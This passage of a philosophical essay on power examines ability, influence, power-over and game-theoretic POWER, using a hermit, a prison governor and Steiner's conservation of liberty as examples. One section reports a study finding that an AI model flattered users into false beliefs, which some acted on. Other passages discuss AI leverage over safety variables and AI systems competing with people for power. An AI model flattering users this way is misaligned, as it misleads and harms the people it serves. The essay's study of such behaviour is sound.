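A score for influence, high or low, therefore doesn't show whether anyone has lost options. In one of the games that Jaques and colleagues studied, an agent learned to move only when it was going after apples. A second agent could tell from these movements that there were apples beyond its own field of view. The second agent kept all its options and had better information.

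Unlike M, the average influence depends on A's habits. If the professor threatened Jones 99 times out of 100, his average influence would fall to about 0.06 bits, and if he always threatened him, it would be zero. The kindly master would also score zero, because he never gives an order. Taking the maximum over all the ways A could act, as the formula for empowerment does, would raise both scores above zero. The result would measure what A could get B to do, which is closer to Pettit's concern.

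### Influence over belief and value

The power that Lukes described leaves few traces, but conversations with AI assistants at least leave a transcript. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude held between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain both work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

Under their definition, a person is *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. External options don't count, so a prisoner who understands his position and acts on his own values is empowered in this sense. The hermit could still fly anywhere, but she would be disempowered if her ship's computer had falsely convinced her that enemies were following her.

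A person's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, in three categories. In *reality distortion*, the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs. In *value judgement distortion*, the user hands moral judgements to the assistant. In *action distortion*, the user hands over decisions or actions that involve personal values, such as what to write to a partner. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe in each category.

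Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, reality distortion potential, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two kinds occurred at rates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. But Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the 0.076% rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

Moderate cases were much more common, especially in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health had moderate or severe potential in at least one category. The figure for software development, which made up around 40% of all use, was below 1%.

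The researchers also found signs that the potential had become real in 0.048% of conversations for reality distortion and 0.018% for action distortion. They found none for value judgement distortion. Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of beliefs the assistant had confirmed. Others had sent messages it drafted and regretted them, saying things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, since someone who regrets taking advice may never come back to say so.

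The ratings are less exact than the percentages suggest. More than 95% of the AI model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. A rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The broad contrast between personal and technical subjects is more reliable than any single figure.

It is also unclear how much of this is control by the assistant. Dahl's measure depends on what users would have believed or done without it, which the transcripts cannot show. In cases of reality distortion, the assistant seldom invented falsehoods. Most often it flattered users by agreeing with what they already believed, and they asked for more. Users seem to have influenced the assistant too, since they got it to agree with them. The transcripts also don't show the assistant deliberately changing anyone's incentives, which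 Dowding's social power would require.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of positive ratings than average. The share was below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their own values, but above average when there were signs that a user had adopted false beliefs. This is the difficulty with Lukes's kind of power, because people whose beliefs have changed may see nothing to complain about.

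## Whether an agent with many options and no influence is powerful

Power-over requires a second person, so the hermit with the spacecraft has none of it. She is powerful only if power-to is enough. One can argue that it is, because power is the ability to bring about outcomes and she can bring about a great many.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. Some theorists deny that power is an ability one person can have alone. Others accept that it is, but doubt that the hermit has as much power as she seems to.

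### Power as an ability

In his book *Power*, the philosopher Peter Morriss gave a well-known defence of the view that power is an ability. Part of the case is that power-over is one kind of power-to, as Hobbes's list of powers implied. Parietti credits Morriss with stating this point clearly and thinks it should be settled by now. Lukes at first resisted it and later accepted it, though he remained more interested in power over others. The hermit's power to fly to Saturn, by contrast, is a power-to that isn't a power over anyone.

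Morriss also distinguishes an ability from its use and from the resources behind it. A hermit who stays at home all year has as much power as one who travels, and theorists who look only at what people do commit the *exercise fallacy*. Dowding reports that Morriss calls reducing power to resources the *vehicle fallacy*. For example, the hermit's spacecraft would give no power to someone who couldn't fly it.

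Morriss separates *ability*, what someone could do in suitable circumstances, from *ableness*, what she can do in her actual circumstances. If a storm grounds the ship, the hermit still has the ability to reach Saturn, but she lacks the ableness to go today.

*Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (Abizadeh, 2025) attributes to Morriss the view that people need the concept of power for three purposes: working out how to achieve their aims, deciding who is responsible for what happens, and judging how well a society is arranged. The hermit's abilities matter for all three, whether or not anybody obeys her. Suppose a ship breaks down and she is the only person who could reach it. The crew need to know that she can. If she ignores their call, they can blame her, which would be unfair if she had been unable to come. Someone comparing her society with one where nobody may leave home would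 count her freedom to travel as an advantage of her society.

The philosopher Rainer Forst defines power as the capacity to motivate other people by influencing the reasons on which they think and act, which would exclude the hermit. Gilabert, in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, objects that this leaves out physical force. A dictator's threat to imprison someone works only if the victim believes the dictator has the power to do it, and locking a cell door doesn't require persuading the prisoner of anything. Gilabert defines power as the extent to which agents can voluntarily determine whether an outcome occurs. He wants the definition to cover technology and people's power over themselves as well, so the hermit qualifies.

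### Arendt on power and strength

Hannah Arendt (1969), in *On Violence*, defined power as the human ability to act "in concert". It belongs to a group and lasts only while the group stays together. An individual can have *strength*, which is independent of other people, but not power, and Arendt thought "a powerful man" was only a metaphor for a strong one. Tools multiply strength and can eventually replace it. On this account, the hermit is very strong, largely because of her ship, but has no power.

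In a passage from *The Origins of Totalitarianism* that The Marginalian (2016) reproduces, Arendt more bluntly calls isolated people "powerless by definition". She was writing about people whom a tyranny had cut off from one another, and she allowed that someone in isolation may still be able to add something of their own to the world, as the hermit can.

Arendt defines power this way mainly because rulers depend on support. During the unrest of 1968, President de Gaulle left Paris to see his generals in Germany and won them over with concessions. Arendt remarks that he would not have needed to go if commands had been enough. In New York, officials asked the passengers on a defective subway train to get off, and the passengers refused. The line stopped for four hours, affecting more than 50,000 people. The prison governor is in the same position as these officials, because his orders work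 only while the guards carry them out.

The hermit's strength doesn't depend on staff. If she had once led an expedition whose members then went home, she would still have the ship, but the crew's power would be gone. Arendt wrote that people's power vanishes "the moment they disperse", and Markell (2011), in *Power, Arrest, Dispersal*, points out that dispersing is different from pausing. A crew keeps its power when it rests for the night but loses it when its members scatter to different planets.

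Arendt's distinction helps to explain why heavily armed governments can collapse within days. But it doesn't show who will win a conflict, because she also held that violence can always destroy power. A lone hermit with a destructive enough weapon could defeat a united community, even though the community would have all the power in her sense. She also recognised that robot soldiers would remove a ruler's need for supporters and might let one man destroy anyone he pleased by pushing a button. So her claim that rulers need other people depends partly on their guards being human, and machines could replace those guards.

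### Abilities that rest on other people

Pansardi (2011) argued in *'Power to' and 'Power over'* that power-to in social life depends on social relations, as power-over does, and that the two are therefore aspects of a single concept. In a passage that appears in *Conversation analysis and power*, she says that both consist in changing someone else's incentives and obtaining a particular outcome.

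Ordinary abilities support her more often than one might expect. Abizadeh observes that even lifting a boulder is partly a social power, because other people could stop you and the rules of property help determine whether they do. In Adrian Mitchell's novel *Man Friday*, Friday tells his fellow islanders that people in cold England can live indoors only if they pay someone. When the tribe's doctor asks why they don't build their own huts, Friday explains that they can't because the land belongs to others. The English know how to build a hut, but the law has left most of them without land to build on.

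The hermit's options also depend on other people. She may have needed someone to build her ship, and she can't sing a duet, win an election or have a surgeon take out her appendix. A clerk with a few friends could do at least two of these. Her option set is huge if we count only places to go and things to build, but much smaller when compared with everything people usually want. Lukes (2012) describes power in general as the capacity to bring about significant effects, and adds that the effects of social and political power are significant to people's lives. Building a palace on an uninhabited moon would hardly count as social or political power by this standard.

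In a 2012 reply to Pansardi, Morriss agreed that people depend on one another, and thought the point worth making against followers of Robert Nozick, a philosopher of property rights, who in his view overlook it. But he called it a substantive point, meaning one about how the world works, that doesn't affect the concept of power as an ability. Similarly, the fact that crops depend on rain doesn't change what the word "harvest" means.

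He also wanted a narrower definition of power-over. A highway robber changes his victim's incentives, but a customer who buys a car at the seller's price does not, at least if the seller already had a price in mind and would go no lower. Suppose you have enough money to buy Ben's car or Clara's, but not both. We can easily describe this as a power to buy either car, but Morriss asks how much power it would give you over Ben.

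The hermit shows why Morriss is right about the concept of power. If everyone else died tonight, she could still fly to Saturn tomorrow, and that ability can't consist in relations with people who no longer exist. But Pansardi was writing about power in social life, and she is right about most actual abilities there. Who can build a hut in England, for example, depends on other people, and a theory that ignored their part would get it badly wrong.

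### The governor who gets little that he wants

In 2021 Abizadeh proposed a more detailed vocabulary, which Kolodny (2023) describes in *Partners and Patients* as a "grammar" with four places: the agent, the type of outcome, the people who assist, and the people despite whom the agent succeeds. Besides power-to and power-over, it includes *power-with*, which relies on others' assistance, and *power-despite*, which is effective despite others' resistance. A single ability may fit all four descriptions. The prison governor can get the prisoners up at six, with the guards' help and despite the prisoners' wish to sleep, and this is also power over the prisoners. The hermit's ability to fly to Saturn is only power-to.

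The governor commands several hundred people but can secure little that he wants, so he may have power or only a role. Abizadeh describes the core of power as the capacity to obtain what one might want, and tests for it by asking whether an outcome would come about if the agent favoured it. Suppose the governor came to favour a later waking time of seven. If the prisoners would then get up at seven, he has power over when they get up. If the ministry would overrule him before the change took effect, he only announces a time that the ministry sets.

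The governor still has a part in enforcing the earlier hour. Abizadeh doesn't require an agent's contribution to be decisive. In one of his examples, three assassins push a car off a cliff when any two would be enough, and each has some power together with the others. But the governor's part in getting everyone up at six doesn't help him get seven o'clock instead.

Power over others doesn't have to benefit the person who has it. John Stuart Mill deplored the power that Victorian law gave him over his wife, and he couldn't free her from it unless the law changed. Abizadeh thinks Mill still had the power, since he would have got his way if he had wanted to use it. So the governor has power if he can choose the hour, even if all he wants is a month by the sea.

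The governor also has options, though they concern when other people get up. Parietti insists that power over someone must also be power to obtain or prevent something. So an agent can have many options without controlling anyone, as the hermit does, but can't control anyone without having options. To control when people get up, the governor must have at least two times to choose from, though he might not care about any of his options.

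Abizadeh also describes a case that is almost the reverse of the hermit's. An old mafia boss is bedridden and could no longer punish a disloyal henchman, but his henchmen have anticipated his wishes for so long that they can't imagine doing anything else. He gets most of what he wants without doing or saying anything, whereas the hermit has to do everything herself. Both have the capacity to obtain what they might want.

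Barry and Dowding would probably call this luck, because the old man does nothing. Abizadeh replies that the results would change if the old man's wishes changed. He contrasts this with a neighbour who happens to splash water on your parched garden. You benefit, but you have no power over the watering if it would have happened whatever you preferred. This seems a sensible way to tell power from luck, but an observer would need to know what happens when the old man wants something different, which may take years to find out.

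### A rival and a well

Suppose a rival with an identical ship lands beside the hermit. Her skills and equipment haven't changed. If he has come to look at the stars, she may lose nothing. If he parks across the only launch ramp, she still has the ability to reach Saturn but can't go unless she can get him to move. While she was alone, nobody could resist her, so the question of power-despite never arose. Now whether she can leave depends on it. On the view Hobbes took in *The Elements of Law*, two equal rivals who opposed each other would have no power left.

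His arrival might also widen her options. He could help her lift a beam that is too heavy for her alone, which would give her some power-with. If she could frighten him into moving his ship, she would have power over him. Arendt would see power only in the joint lifting, and would call the threat violence or a means to violence.

Now suppose there is no rival, and the hermit has settled for a while beside a well that she owns. Forty settlers live an hour's walk away. They have their own well and never think about hers. One summer their well runs dry, and hers is the only other one within reach. She hasn't learned, bought or built anything, and she may not know what has happened.

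Suppose that before the drought, the chance that a certain settler would mend her roof was 2%, whether or not she threatened to lock her pump unless he did. Dahl's measure M, the difference her action makes to that probability, was then 0. After the drought, the same threat might raise the chance to 95%, which would make M 0.93, and the whole increase would come from a change in somebody else's well.

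The hermit could always pump water and lock the pump, so her own abilities haven't changed, but she can now achieve more by using them. She can get other people to mend a roof, so her ableness has grown along with her influence. If it rains and the settlers' well fills up again, she will lose both gains, though her skills and equipment will be the same as before.

The hermit might not need to make the threat. Abizadeh describes a government that keeps corporate taxes low because it expects the owner of a giant corporation to move elsewhere if they rise. The owner needn't lobby or even think about the government. In the same way, the settlers might mend the roof without being asked, in case the hermit became difficult. They would also be dominated in Pettit's sense if they had no protection against her locking the pump, even if she gave the water away.

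But "owns" assumes that the settlers will accept, or be made to accept, the hermit's claim. Arendt points out that many people acting together can always overpower one strong individual. If the forty decided that water belonged to everyone, they could break the lock. The hermit's influence lasts only if they respect her claim, if someone else would enforce it, or if she has weapons that offset their numbers. Pansardi's point fully applies here, because the power to sell or withhold water depends on what other people will tolerate.

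The different accounts therefore disagree about what has changed in each case:

| Account | Hermit alone | After the rival lands | After the settlers' well runs dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability (Morriss) | Large | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Ableness (Morriss) | Large | Smaller if he blocks her, larger if he helps | Larger |
| Power-over (Dahl) | None | Some, if she can change what he does | Large, while the settlers respect or fear her claim |
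| Power of a group (Arendt) | None | Some, if the two act together | None of her own, unless others support her claim |

### Words and predictions

Much of this dispute is about terminology. While the hermit is alone, Morriss and Arendt would both expect her to reach Saturn if she tried, and neither would expect her to influence anyone. If Arendt called her strong and Morriss called her powerful, no experiment could settle which of them was right. Gilabert advises judging a definition by the purpose it serves, and the purposes that Morriss lists give good reasons to count what a person can do alone. On that basis the hermit is powerful. But it is clearer to say that she has a great deal of power-to, because most people who hear that someone is powerful will assume that she has influence too.

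The choice of words still affects research. Pratto (2020) argues that many studies of power miss the reasons people want to understand it, such as its effects on how long and how well they live, partly because of poor definitions. Researchers who looked only for commands would miss what the ship does for the hermit. If they looked only at what she could do by herself, they would miss that the settlers could die without the well.

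Other differences between the accounts change what an observer should expect. If the hermit's influence comes from the well, it should disappear when the settlers find water somewhere else, and a bigger spacecraft shouldn't bring it back. If the governor's orders depend on the guards, a strike by them should end his control within a day. A strike on Earth would affect the hermit only if she needed spare parts. The distinction between power and a role matters to a prisoner who wants a later breakfast. Persuading the governor will work only if he really chooses the hour. Otherwise the prisoner would do better to write to the ministry.

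## What an agent can reach when others also act

The rival who landed beside the hermit could block her launch ramp, leave it clear or give her some of his fuel. So calling a place "within her reach" could mean that she can get there whatever he does, that she can get there given what he is likely to do, or that she could get there if he helped.

Stavrianos and Turner (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, draw the same distinction with a team project. You have a goal for the finished work, and so does each of your teammates. At best, they ask what you want and carry it out. At worst, they spend the meeting "breaking your knees and your laptop". Usually they pursue goals of their own, which partly agree with yours. For any one goal, there are three numbers to work out:

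Guaranteed value = max over your actions of [min over the others' actions of your reward]

Expected value = max over your actions of [average over the others' likely actions of your reward]

Assisted value = max over your actions and theirs of your reward

The guaranteed value is never higher than the expected value, which is never higher than the assisted value. All three are equal when there are no other agents.

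### What an agent can guarantee

Game theorists study guarantees with a *game form*, which consists of the players, the strategies open to each, and the outcome of each combination of strategies. A game form leaves out what the players want. Miller (2007), in *Power in Game Forms*, recommends it for that reason as a framework for analysing power.

Moulin and Peleg (1982), in *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory*, described power in voting committees with an *effectivity function*. For every group of players, it lists the sets of outcomes that the group can guarantee, meaning that the group has a strategy that keeps the outcome within the set whatever everyone else does. The definition uses sets because a group can often narrow down the possible outcomes without being able to choose a single one.

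*Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (Kroupa and Teheux, 2014) connects this with the first of the three formulas. If the reward is 1 for outcomes in X and 0 for all others, the guaranteed value is 1 when the group can guarantee X and 0 when it can't.

A survey by Peleg and Holzman (2017), *Representations of Political Power Structures by Strategically Stable Game Forms*, gives the example of a kingmaker who names one of two candidates as king for the day. The king then picks one of three alternatives. None of the three players can guarantee anything alone, because the kingmaker doesn't control what the king picks and neither candidate can be sure of becoming king. But any two can guarantee whichever alternative they like. The kingmaker can name a candidate who agrees to pick it, or the two candidates can agree that whoever becomes king will pick it. Similarly,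 the prison governor can guarantee very little without his guards.

In every game form, if A can guarantee a result, B cannot guarantee an incompatible one. Suppose that A had a strategy that always put the outcome in X, that B had a strategy that always put it in Y, and that X and Y had no outcome in common. A and B could play these strategies at the same time, and the outcome would then have to be in both X and Y, which is impossible. The proof does not depend on what A and B want. *Beyond Ability* (Wang, 2026) derives the same limit from more basic conditions on effectivity functions.

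The reverse is not true, because B may be unable to prevent a result that A cannot guarantee. In an example from Peleg (1998), *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights*, two people each put on a white or a blue shirt without seeing the other's choice. Each can guarantee the colour of their own shirt, but neither can guarantee or prevent a match.

Wang calls this position *full inability*, meaning that a player can guarantee neither a result nor its opposite. Wang suggests that people who contain an AI system might want it to be fully unable to determine critical safety variables, such as whether a breach occurs, because a system that could guarantee safety might use this as leverage. This requirement seems too strict, because a system that could always prevent a breach by doing nothing would fail it. A system could pass only if other people could cause a breach whatever it did.

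### Choosing first and choosing second

Game theorists call the definition used so far the α (alpha) version. It requires one strategy that works whatever the others do. The β (beta) version requires only that, for each thing the others might do, there is some strategy that works against it. A player who is effective in the β sense could get the result if she knew what the others were going to do.

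In the shirt example, each person is β-effective for both a match and a difference, since someone who knew that the other had chosen white could put on white too, or a different color. The limit on guarantees doesn't apply to β-effectiveness, because one person can be β-effective for a match while the other is β-effective for a difference, even though they could not both choose after seeing the other's shirt.

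Peleg then changes the rules so that the second person sees the first person's shirt before choosing. She can now guarantee either a match or a difference. The first person has lost no guarantee, because he can still wear either colour and could never guarantee how the two shirts would compare. So one player's guaranteed options can grow without shrinking the other's. But the first person has lost some power in the β sense, because if her plan is always to wear the other colour, he can't produce a match even if he knows the plan.

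This kind of gain is possible only when there are results that neither player can guarantee or prevent. *An Existence Theorem of Nash Equilibrium in Coq and Isabelle* (2017) shows that a two-player game form is *determined* exactly when, for each set of outcomes, either player 1 can force the outcome into the set or player 2 can force it out. The limit on guarantees means that both can't be true of the same set, so exactly one is. If a rule change keeps the possible outcomes the same and the game form determined, player 1 can gain a guarantee only if player 2 loses one. *On Nash-Solvability of Finite Two-Person Tight Vector Game Forms* (2022) calls determined game forms *tight*. In these games, a player who knows the opponent's move in advance can achieve only what she could guarantee without knowing it.

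The shirt game is determined when the second person chooses last, but not when the two people choose at the same time. More generally, Miller writes that some groups gain power at nobody's expense as power relations become more determinate, while other changes give a group more power at the expense of everyone outside it.

What a player can guarantee also depends on the current situation. Abdou (2008) points out in *Stability Index of Interaction forms* that an ordinary effectivity function counts only the power a group has in every situation. Abdou's *local* version lets that power vary between situations. For example, the hermit gains influence when the settlers' well runs dry. An ordinary function covering both wet and dry summers would omit this influence because she has it only in the dry ones.

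### Two rooms and a lock

Suppose A and B each paint their own room in one of three colours, and each cares only about their own room. If each colour's reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1, as with the three exits earlier, both have a POWER of 0.75. A then buys a fourth colour, green, and A's POWER rises to 0.8. B can still paint their room any of the same three colours whatever A does, so B's POWER stays at 0.75.

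Strictly speaking, B has lost one guarantee. Before A bought the paint, B could be certain that A's room would not be green. If B hates green and walks past the room every day, that loss matters. A's new colour leaves B no worse off only because B doesn't care about A's room.

A lock is different. Suppose B is in the room with three exits, which is worth 0.75 to B on average. A acquires a lock that closes two of the doors, always the same two. When it is on, B has to take whatever is behind the third door, which is worth 0.5 on average. B can see which doors are open before choosing. If A turns the lock on 1% of the time, without regard to B's goal, B's expected value is

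0.99 × 0.75 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.7475

B's guaranteed value is only 0.5, because A could turn the lock on at any time. B could previously guarantee reaching any of three places but can now guarantee only one.

| A's use of the lock | B's expected value | B's guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| A has no lock | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Never | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1% of the time | 0.7475 | 0.5 |
| Half the time | 0.625 | 0.5 |
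| Always | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The guaranteed value falls as soon as A has the lock and then stays the same however often A uses it. The expected value falls only with use. Pettit's worry about domination concerns the guaranteed value, while Carter and Kramer's objection to that worry relies on the expected value.

Giving A other abilities would change the numbers again. If A knew B's goal and could choose which door to leave open, A could leave B only the worst of the three places, and B's guaranteed value would be 0.25. If A also had the key to a fourth door, B's assisted value would be 0.8.

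The expected value is only as reliable as the estimate of A's habits, and A could have a change of mind, like the master in Pettit's example. The guaranteed value allows for this, but it is a very demanding standard for everyday life. Any of a thousand strangers could stop you on your way to the shops, so you can't strictly guarantee that you will get there. It seems reasonable to rely on expected values for the strangers, who have no reason to stop you, and to give more weight to guaranteed values when one party has a lock and might later want to use it.

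Bervoets (2009), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Predictability of Outcomes in an Interactive Setting*, observes that people who cannot influence the outcome may feel that they have little freedom, however many options they have. When others also act, each option leads to a set of possible outcomes. One of Bervoets's rankings compares situations by the option with the fewest possible outcomes in each, and a situation ranks higher when that number is smaller. This ranking measures only predictability, not how many options a person has, so a prisoner whose every day was identical would get the best possible score.

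### POWER for several players

Turner at first thought that power among several agents might be the ability to enforce your will against everyone else's best efforts, which is the guaranteed version. He later decided, as he recalled in a comment on the article, that this "wasn't quite right". He and Stavrianos instead take the other players' strategies as given and ask how well a player could do in reply. Their definition is

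POWER(i, σ) = E[max over a of f(t, a, σ₋ᵢ)]

Here σ is a *strategy profile*, one strategy for each player, and σ₋ᵢ is σ without player i's strategy. Player i's goal, t, is drawn at random from a distribution that everyone knows. A strategy may depend on the player's goal and may include random choices. The function f is the average reward player i would get from action a with goal t, given how the others play. E is the average over player i's possible goals.

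This is an expected value, so in the lock example B's POWER is 0.7475 if A uses the lock 1% of the time, and 0.75 if A never uses it. A lock that A owns but never uses therefore has no effect on B's POWER. One reader of the article also objected that this version requires finding out what the other players will actually do, which the guaranteed version doesn't.

Player i's own strategy doesn't appear in the formula. A player who makes mistakes has as much POWER as one who plays perfectly against the same opponents, because POWER measures the best available reply, whether or not the player makes it.

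The formula also holds the other players' strategies fixed, so it leaves out a player's ability to change them. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Turner points out that a driver who can convince the other that she will tear off her steering wheel can bully him into swerving. She benefits from giving up an option because he changes his plan. Stavrianos and Turner decided not to cover this kind of power, though it is an important part of power-over.

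### The constant-sum theorem

Stavrianos and Turner proved a theorem about *constant-sum games*, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total, c. The theorem uses the *Nash equilibrium*, a strategy profile (one strategy for each player) in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

The theorem is that in a constant-sum game where payoffs total c, the players' POWER adds up to at least c, and to exactly c if and only if their strategy profile σ is a Nash equilibrium.

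The proof compares each player's POWER with the average reward the player actually gets when everyone follows σ, which can be written U(i, σ). For any goal, the reward from the best action is at least as high as the average reward from the actions that player i actually takes, because the highest of several numbers is never below their average. Averaging over goals gives

POWER(i, σ) ≥ U(i, σ)

The next step is to add this up over all the players. Their rewards add up to c in every outcome, so their average rewards also add up to c:

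Sum of POWER(i, σ) ≥ sum of U(i, σ) = c

No player's POWER(i, σ) can be lower than their average reward U(i, σ), so the two sums are equal only if POWER(i, σ) = U(i, σ) for every player. This happens exactly when each player, whatever their goal, plays only best replies to the others, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

In matching pennies, for example, two players, Even and Odd, each show heads or tails. Even gets 1 if the coins match, Odd gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0, so the payoffs always sum to c = 1. If both players show heads at random half the time, neither can expect to win more than half the games. Each has a POWER of 0.5, and the total is 1.

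Suppose Even shows heads 80% of the time, while Odd still plays heads and tails equally. Odd could win 80% of the games by always showing tails, so Odd's POWER is 0.8. Even's POWER is still 0.5, because Even wins half the games on average whichever side it shows. The total is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, although the players' actual winnings still add up to 1.

The extra 0.3 is what Odd gives up by not taking advantage of Even's habit. The habit doesn't yet hurt Even's chance of winning, because every strategy wins half the time while Odd shows heads and tails equally often. If Odd notices the habit and always shows tails, Odd will win 80% of the games. But Even could then win every game by always showing tails too, so Even's POWER rises to 1 and the total to 1.8.

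Stavrianos and Turner write that the players' collective POWER tends to fall as their strategies improve. It is lowest when everyone plays a best reply, but it can rise before then, as it does when Odd learns to exploit Even.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who commented on the article, thought it might be a problem that total POWER is greater when everybody plays badly. He suggested also defining a "useful power", equal to a player's share of the total. Turner replied that this would be misleading, because it would make a quantity that varies look constant. He had expected the total always to be constant, and was surprised that it wasn't.

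Turner seems right to leave the total as it is, but the total is easy to misread. Two chess beginners both have the power to win, since perfect play by either would beat the other, but they can't both win the same game. Each player's POWER is what that player could get if the others carried on as before. The total adds up results that the players may not be able to achieve together, so a rise in total POWER doesn't mean there is more for them to share.

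### Games without a constant sum

The theorem applies to the lock example if A's reward is always 1 minus B's. Without the lock, A gets 0.25 on average and B gets 0.75. With the lock, A does best to lock the doors every time, and each gets 0.5. A gains 0.25 of POWER, and B loses 0.25. If rewards have a fixed total, POWER at equilibrium does too, but the fixed total of rewards is an assumption of the theorem.

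The assumption is very strong, because A's and B's rewards must add up to the same total for every goal B might have. A's goal therefore has to be the exact opposite of B's, whatever B's is. An AI system that wanted paperclips regardless of what people wanted would not fit this assumption. It might take people's steel, but a fire that destroyed the steel before anyone could use it would be bad for both the system and people.

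The theorem also doesn't show which goals a trained AI system would have. Turner later added a warning to the version on his website, saying that the article treats reward functions as goals, which he now considers a misconception about how training works.

Stavrianos and Turner suggest a wider principle, which they call *power-scarcity*, that when one player gains POWER, another tends to lose it. They proved it only for the constant-sum case, but Stavrianos told a reader that they conjectured it held in other games too. He hoped to show that scarcity depends on how similar the players' goals are, which would give a reason to expect an AI with goals unrelated to ours to compete with us for POWER.

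The painted rooms show that power-scarcity doesn't hold in every game. A's POWER rises from 0.75 to 0.8 when A buys the green paint, and B's doesn't change, even though their goals are unrelated. An AI with goals unrelated to ours might compete with us, but a proof that it would has to rely on something beyond the difference in goals, such as both sides needing the same steel.

At the other extreme are games in which all the players have identical rewards. Even then, a player's POWER can be lower than its maximum, contrary to what Stavrianos and Turner suspected, because players who want the same thing may still fail to coordinate on the best outcome. Suppose two friends want to meet. Meeting at the harbour is worth 1 to each of them, meeting at the market 0.5, and missing each other 0. If each expects the other at the market, both will go there, since neither gains by going to the harbour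 alone. This is a Nash equilibrium in which each has a POWER of 0.5. If they agree to meet at the harbour instead, each will have a POWER of 1.

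## The argument that the total amount of freedom or power is fixed

The constant-sum theorem applies only if the players' rewards have a fixed total. The philosopher Hillel Steiner went further and claimed that the total amount of freedom is fixed, whatever people want. In *An Essay on Rights* (1994), he called this the Law of Conservation of Liberty and wrote that there is "no such thing as an absolute loss of (or gain in) individual liberty" (quoted in David Schmidtz's 1996 review, *Comments on Hillel Steiner's Essay on Rights*). If Steiner is right, the hermit cannot become freer by building a better ship unless other people become less free by the same amount.

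In an earlier paper, *How Free*, Steiner (1983) quotes a remark by Karl Marx that makes the idea easier to believe. Marx said that freedom of the press still exists in a land of censorship, but only the government has it. When a censor stops an editor from printing a story, the power to decide what appears has passed from the editor to the censor.

### Steiner's premises

Steiner starts from the premise that actions need a place and often some objects. Taking a seat on a bus, for example, requires a particular seat at a particular time. He therefore describes freedom as "the actual and subjunctive possession of physical things", a phrase that Simmonds (1995) quotes in *The Analytical Foundations of Justice*. You possess a thing subjunctively if you don't have it now but would have it if you chose to act.

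Steiner's next premise is that two people cannot both have the same thing at the same time. Boris Becker and John McEnroe were both free to compete at Wimbledon in 1990, but Steiner says they could not both have been free to win.

He also holds that only other people can make someone unfree. If a snowdrift blocks your door, you are unable to leave, but you are unfree to leave only if somebody locks you in. Freedom in this sense differs from power-to, which a snowdrift can reduce.

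Suppose two settlers have one spade between them for a week. If one has it for four days, the other has it for three. If the first gets a fifth day, the other is left with two, and the total is still seven. Steiner thinks the same is true of every place and object, so people can redistribute freedom but cannot create or destroy it. If he is right, Schmidtz points out, nobody can justify invading some people's liberty on the grounds that it increases the total.

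This argument is partly right. Bader observes in *Liberty and justice* that enforcing property rights prevents everyone except the owner from using a thing, so the owner's freedom reduces other people's. *Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 3* points out that slave-owners lost the freedom to beat and confine people when American slavery was abolished, though they should never have had it. According to the essay, this loss probably can't be subtracted from what the slaves gained, because it is unclear what the unit would be. Steiner's law implies that abolition could not have changed the total amount of freedom.

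### Can inventions add freedom?

The settlers could make a second spade, which would add to the stock of objects. Andreas Schmidt (2013), in *Freedom and its Distribution*, takes Steiner to mean that freedom is constant only while the amount of space and the stock of objects stay the same. But Steiner also denied that new things make people freer overall. He told Schmidtz that new options come with enough "unoptions" to leave the net change at zero. For example, we can fetch a can of beer from the refrigerator, which nobody in ancient Athens could do. But our neighbours would stop us from taking beer out of their refrigerators, and nobody stopped the Athenians from doing that.

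Simmonds objects that this assumes what Steiner has to prove. An ancient Athenian couldn't take a beer from the refrigerator of the Vice-Chancellor of Cambridge, and neither can we. But we can take one from our own, so we seem to have gained something and lost nothing. Steiner can reply that nobody prevented the Athenian from taking one, but that reply works only if freedom is, in his words, "a social relation, not a technological one".

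There are reasons to care about who keeps whom out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) describes the view that it can matter whether other people are responsible for a limit, even if this doesn't change what someone can do. A settler who is too ill to climb a hill might still resent a sign forbidding her to climb it. But if the conservation law is only about who keeps whom out, we can't use it to determine whether people can do more than before.

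The law also depends on an unusual way of counting freedom, as a sum of shares. Suppose forty settlers each get a refrigerator. Each can open her own, and 39 neighbours stop her from opening theirs. If we subtract her new unfreedoms from her new freedoms, the result is 1 − 39 = −38, so by this count the refrigerators have made everyone less free. The result would be zero only if there were just two settlers. But if we count the fraction of the refrigerators each settler can open, each has a share of 1/40, and the shares add up to 1. They would still add up to 1 if each settler had a hundred refrigerators.

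Kramer (2003) develops Steiner's approach but treats freedom as a kind of ability. On his view, an ancient Athenian was neither free nor unfree to open a refrigerator. When someone builds one, the owner becomes free to open it and her neighbours become unfree to do so, but the neighbours lose no freedom they had before.

### Things that people can share

Even with a fixed stock of objects, the total amount of freedom can change if more than one person is free to use the same thing. If a bus has one empty seat and two standing passengers, neither of whom is going to sit, each is free to sit because the other wouldn't get in the way. Schmidtz uses a similar example, and another based on Steiner's own example of a tennis match. Becker and McEnroe were each free to concede, since neither was stopping the other, although they could not both have conceded.

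Steiner's definition of freedom supports Schmidtz here. Each passenger possesses the seat subjunctively, because each would have it if they tried to take it. Kramer argues more generally that we cannot know whether someone was free to do something until we know how other people would have responded to the attempt. A passenger wasn't free to take the seat if the other passenger would have raced her to it and won.

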